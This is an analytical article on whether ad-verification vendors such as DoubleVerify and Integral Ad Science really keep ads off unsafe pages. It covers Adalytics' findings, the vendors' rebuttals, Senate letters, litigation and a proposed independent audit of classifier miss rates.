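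### "100% brand safe"

Adalytics began its August 2024 study after the head of global media at a multinational company asked for a review of the company's ads. The company's agency, buying platform and verification vendor had all said its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics found the company's ads on pages with pornographic titles, even though the company was paying for keyword blocking and for checks before and after the bid.

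Adalytics then looked for the same problem elsewhere. Marketers from several multinational brands picked out the pages on a list that they would consider unsafe for their ads. Most were on Fandom, a large site where fans write wikis about games, films and television. One page's title called for the lynching of Black people, and another repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. Ads for companies including Microsoft, Ikea and Disney appeared on pages from this list.

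The evidence linking those ads to the vendors varies in strength. Many ads loaded code from DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, but such code may only check whether a person could see the ad. Some ads also carried a coded message from the buying platform. When decoded, it included labels such as "charge-maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety", which suggests the advertiser was paying for brand-safety data on that ad.

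The best evidence is Integral Ad Science's own ratings, which Fandom's pages loaded before each auction. The company rated a page with a racial slur in its title "very low" risk in all seven of its standard categories, including hate speech and offensive language. A page titled "Child pornography" received the same seven ratings. It rated a CNN article about a Blue Origin space capsule high risk for adult content and an article about pumpkin spice lattes medium risk for alcohol.

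Other examples are less clear. In 10 of the 12 months from April 2023, at least one archived copy of the Washington Post's front page was rated medium risk for violence. Front pages often carry violent news, so those ratings may have been right. Either way, an advertiser that blocks medium-risk pages would have avoided the page.

Adalytics used examples that were easy to find, and it states that the study doesn't measure how many ads ran on such pages or how accurate the classifiers are. It also couldn't see whether an advertiser's settings had allowed a placement or whether anyone later refunded the money.

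Others could reproduce the basic observation. In AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*, a reporter opened such pages in a private browser window and saw ads for Lunchables and organic milk. Many of these ads came through retailers' advertising networks, which sell ads to the brands they stock and place some of those ads on other sites.

### How the vendors answered

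DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) calls the results "entirely manufactured" because Adalytics searched for racist terms. It argues that outsiders can't see a customer's settings. For example, an advertiser can put a site on an exceptions list, which overrides any content rating. One of the advertisers in the study had chosen to monitor most of its campaigns without blocking anything. DoubleVerify also found that all the code in the screenshots it received belonged to its services for publishers and was unrelated to the advertisers.

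Integral Ad Science's *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report* similarly says that some of the company's customers monitor their ads without blocking any, and that almost all of the code in the screenshots came from its publisher products.

Both companies are right that the presence of their code proves little, as Adalytics itself had said. Customers' settings can explain why an ad ran on a page, but not why Integral Ad Science gave a "very low" rating to a page with a slur in its title, because the company assigns ratings before it applies any customer's tolerance. In its reply, Integral Ad Science says only that the examples show one part of its product, and doesn't discuss the ratings themselves. Neither company addresses the billing labels.

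The complaint about searching for racist terms is partly right, because such a search can't show how often the filters fail. But a slur in a page's title is about the easiest case a classifier could get, and even a crude keyword list would catch it, so missing one is worse than misjudging a borderline page.

The case against DoubleVerify is weaker than the case against Integral Ad Science. As AdExchanger notes, only Integral Ad Science's ratings were visible in the code of these pages, so nobody outside DoubleVerify knows how it rated them. DoubleVerify says that it accurately classified all the content it was shown and that no customer had raised concerns about the accuracy of its categories, but it didn't publish the ratings. Half a dozen agency buyers and marketers told AdExchanger they had serious doubts about verification vendors' accuracy, though they may not have told DoubleVerify.

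### Ads on an image-hosting site

A second Adalytics report, in February 2025, concerned imgbb.com and its sister site ibb.co, where anyone can upload pictures anonymously. While studying ads shown to bots, Adalytics found an archived page where a major advertiser's ad ran beside what appeared to be explicit imagery of a young child. It reported the page to the authorities. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later examined images that Adalytics had reported and believed they met Canada's legal definition of child sexual abuse material. According to Mishra, the US clearing house for such reports had notified imgbb.com dozens of times between 2021 and 2023, and the documented images and ads date from the same years.

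Several major advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100% of the measured ads on these two sites as safe or suitable. Archived pages showed that some of those advertisers' ads had run beside explicit sexual content.

DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) says that nothing in the report shows its customers' ads beside child abuse imagery, and that imgbb.com accounted for only 0.000047% of the media transactions it had measured in the past 30 days. That is a percentage of all the transactions DoubleVerify measured, on every site, so if there were a trillion, it would represent 470,000. The figure also covers early 2025 instead of the years in question, and it doesn't show what share of the ads on imgbb.com ran beside explicit pictures. DoubleVerify says that the vast majority appeared beside neutral content, and that it had blocked tens of thousands of other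 ads on the site that month.

The statement's more useful disclosure is that DoubleVerify classifies a page only once enough ads have run on it, because rating every page on the internet isn't practical. Many pages on a photo-sharing site may never reach that threshold, because they have few visitors beyond the people who receive the link. Customers who filter pages before bidding can block unrated ones, and most users of DoubleVerify's main pre-bid product do. But DoubleVerify had correctly labelled some of the pages that did reach the threshold "Adult & Sexual", so its classifier could detect the problem on at least some of this site's pages.

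### Letters from the Senate, and what changed

On the day the report came out, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to several of the organisations involved. In their letter to DoubleVerify (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025), they asked how the ads had reached the site, how many pages the company had reported to the authorities since 2021, and how much it had earned from measuring ads on sites known to host such material. They also complained that the company generally withheld long-term page-level data from its customers.

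The letter to the Media Rating Council, also published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), asked how many vendors had ever lost their accreditation for breaking the rules. It also asked whether the technology or the advertisers using it were at fault for such placements, a question the vendors' arguments about settings leave open. A third letter, to the Trustworthy Accountability Group, said that at least nine companies certified by the group had reportedly helped place ads on imgbb.com, according to Senator Blackburn's office.

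DoubleVerify blocked the site and its affiliates for customers while it investigated. It promised stricter classification of image-hosting sites, including those with very few ads, and a new category that lets advertisers avoid file-sharing sites. Later that month, DoubleVerify announced wider access to page-level reports for the open web. That may be the most useful change for validating the service, because an advertiser with a list of page addresses can have its own staff check a sample.

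DoubleVerify also released a tool for avoiding unsuitable content on Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report Cites Tech* connects the tool with the report, but the tool does not cover image-hosting sites. Another verification company, Mediaocean, began working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, according to AdExchanger's *Mediaocean Partners With The Internet Watch Foundation To Report CSAM Content*.

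Such changes deal with known sites and material. They don't show whether the classifiers have become better at recognising an unsafe page on a site that nobody has complained about.

### What the courts have and haven't decided

DoubleVerify has sued Adalytics over a different report, from March 2025, about ads shown to bots instead of people. DoubleVerify argues that the report wrongly implied that customers pay for those ads, because DoubleVerify removes them from the bill after they run.

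On 27 April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland allowed most of the case to proceed, including the false advertising and defamation claims. At this stage the court had to accept DoubleVerify's factual allegations as true (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*), so the ruling doesn't establish that the report was wrong. The judge also noted that the report reads more like an analysis of other companies' products than an attempt to sell Adalytics' own. DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics had a commercial motive.

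The ruling still matters to anyone who publishes a test of a vendor. Adalytics had warned readers not to draw conclusions about blame or scale, but the court found that warning too general to rule out the specific implication at issue, according to Tushnet (2026) in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*. DoubleVerify also alleges that Adalytics showed a draft to journalists but never asked it for comment. Asking a vendor for its records before publication is good research practice anyway, because only the vendor can say what happened to an ad afterwards. Adalytics also sells a competing service, according to the complaint, and gains when advertisers lose confidence in the established ones.

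Investors also filed a class action against DoubleVerify in May 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, and a shareholder sued the company's executives and directors that December. According to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*, the December suit concerns the shift of advertising to closed platforms such as Meta's, where DoubleVerify's technology faced severe limits. That suit won't reveal the classifier's error rates. Nielsen has since acquired DoubleVerify, as reported in afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026).

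### How both sides can be right

A report of 100% safe ads and a folder of screenshots showing the opposite can both be accurate. Suppose a campaign runs ten million ads, of which 2,000 land on unsafe pages for these reasons:

| Why the ad ran there | Ads | In the vendor's report |
|---|---|---|
| The service misjudged the page | 400 | Safe |
| The page inherited its site's good rating | 700 | Safe |
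| The service had never rated the page | 600 | Left out |
| The service rated the page correctly, but the customer only monitored | 300 | Violation |

The vendor reports violations for 300 ads, or 0.003%, so its safety rate rounds to 100%. If it had counted all 2,000 unsafe placements, the rate would still be 99.98%. An investigator who searches for slurs might find 20 of those placements and have a genuine screenshot of each.

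Neither account gives enough information to calculate the miss rate, which depends on how many other ads the service kept off unsafe pages. The campaign report doesn't show that number. Excluding the 300 ads that the customer allowed, 1,700 got past the service. If it stopped another 168,300, it missed 1% of the unsafe placements, but if it stopped only 1,700, it missed half.

The mix of reasons matters because the remedies differ. An advertiser can deal with the problem in the last row of the table by switching on blocking, and the one in the third row by refusing unrated pages, though that also excludes some harmless pages. Only a better product fixes the first two. Inherited ratings can't be the whole explanation on Fandom. Integral Ad Science's servers received each page's full address, and the company rated one page with an explicit title as high risk for adult content. So it was rating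 at least some pages individually, yet it still passed others that should have been easy to flag.

Closed platforms may have the same problems without anyone noticing, so the absence of a scandal on one is weak evidence of safety. AdExchanger points out that Reddit, for example, has plenty of content that advertisers would avoid but doesn't allow the outside code that made Adalytics' method possible.

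### A study that would settle it

The missing study would start with the pages offered to several large advertisers in bid requests, before any filtering. It would save a copy of each page at that moment, since wiki pages and front pages change. Each vendor would supply its page-level ratings and would have to state when a page had no rating or had inherited the rating of its site.

Suppose three services classify a sample of 100,000 pages. All three flag 3,000 pages, all three pass 80,000, and they disagree on the other 17,000. Reviewers could label 500 of the pages that all three flagged, 1,500 of the disputed pages and 3,000 of the pages that all three passed. The last group needs the most labels because only it can contain unsafe pages that every service missed. If reviewers found nothing unsafe among those 3,000 pages, there could still be up to about 80 unsafe pages in the whole group,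 by the rule of three. A service that had caught 900 of 1,000 known unsafe pages could then have a recall as low as about 83%, rather than 90%.

At two minutes a page, two reviewers who didn't see the ratings would each need about four working weeks, a small expense for an industry of this size. Both would need to apply the same written policy, with separate results for each category so that no vendor loses points for not covering celebrity gossip. Smith and colleagues want the whole industry to adopt a shared framework. The FTC's orders against the largest agencies make that harder, but researchers can compare products using their own policy.

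For every unsafe page where an ad ran, the advertiser's logs and settings would show which row of the table above applies, which would answer the senators' question about whether the technology or the customer was at fault. Someone other than a vendor or a competitor should run the study and commit in advance to publishing every service's miss rate and false-alarm rate. The vendors could then challenge individual labels, as long as the reviewers also recheck a sample of the unchallenged ones.

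Smith and colleagues are consulting vendors about how to build a set of human-labelled articles. Until such a set exists, an advertiser can run a smaller test using its own page-level reports. Those reports cover only the pages where its ads ran, so they can't show which harmless pages the filter blocked.
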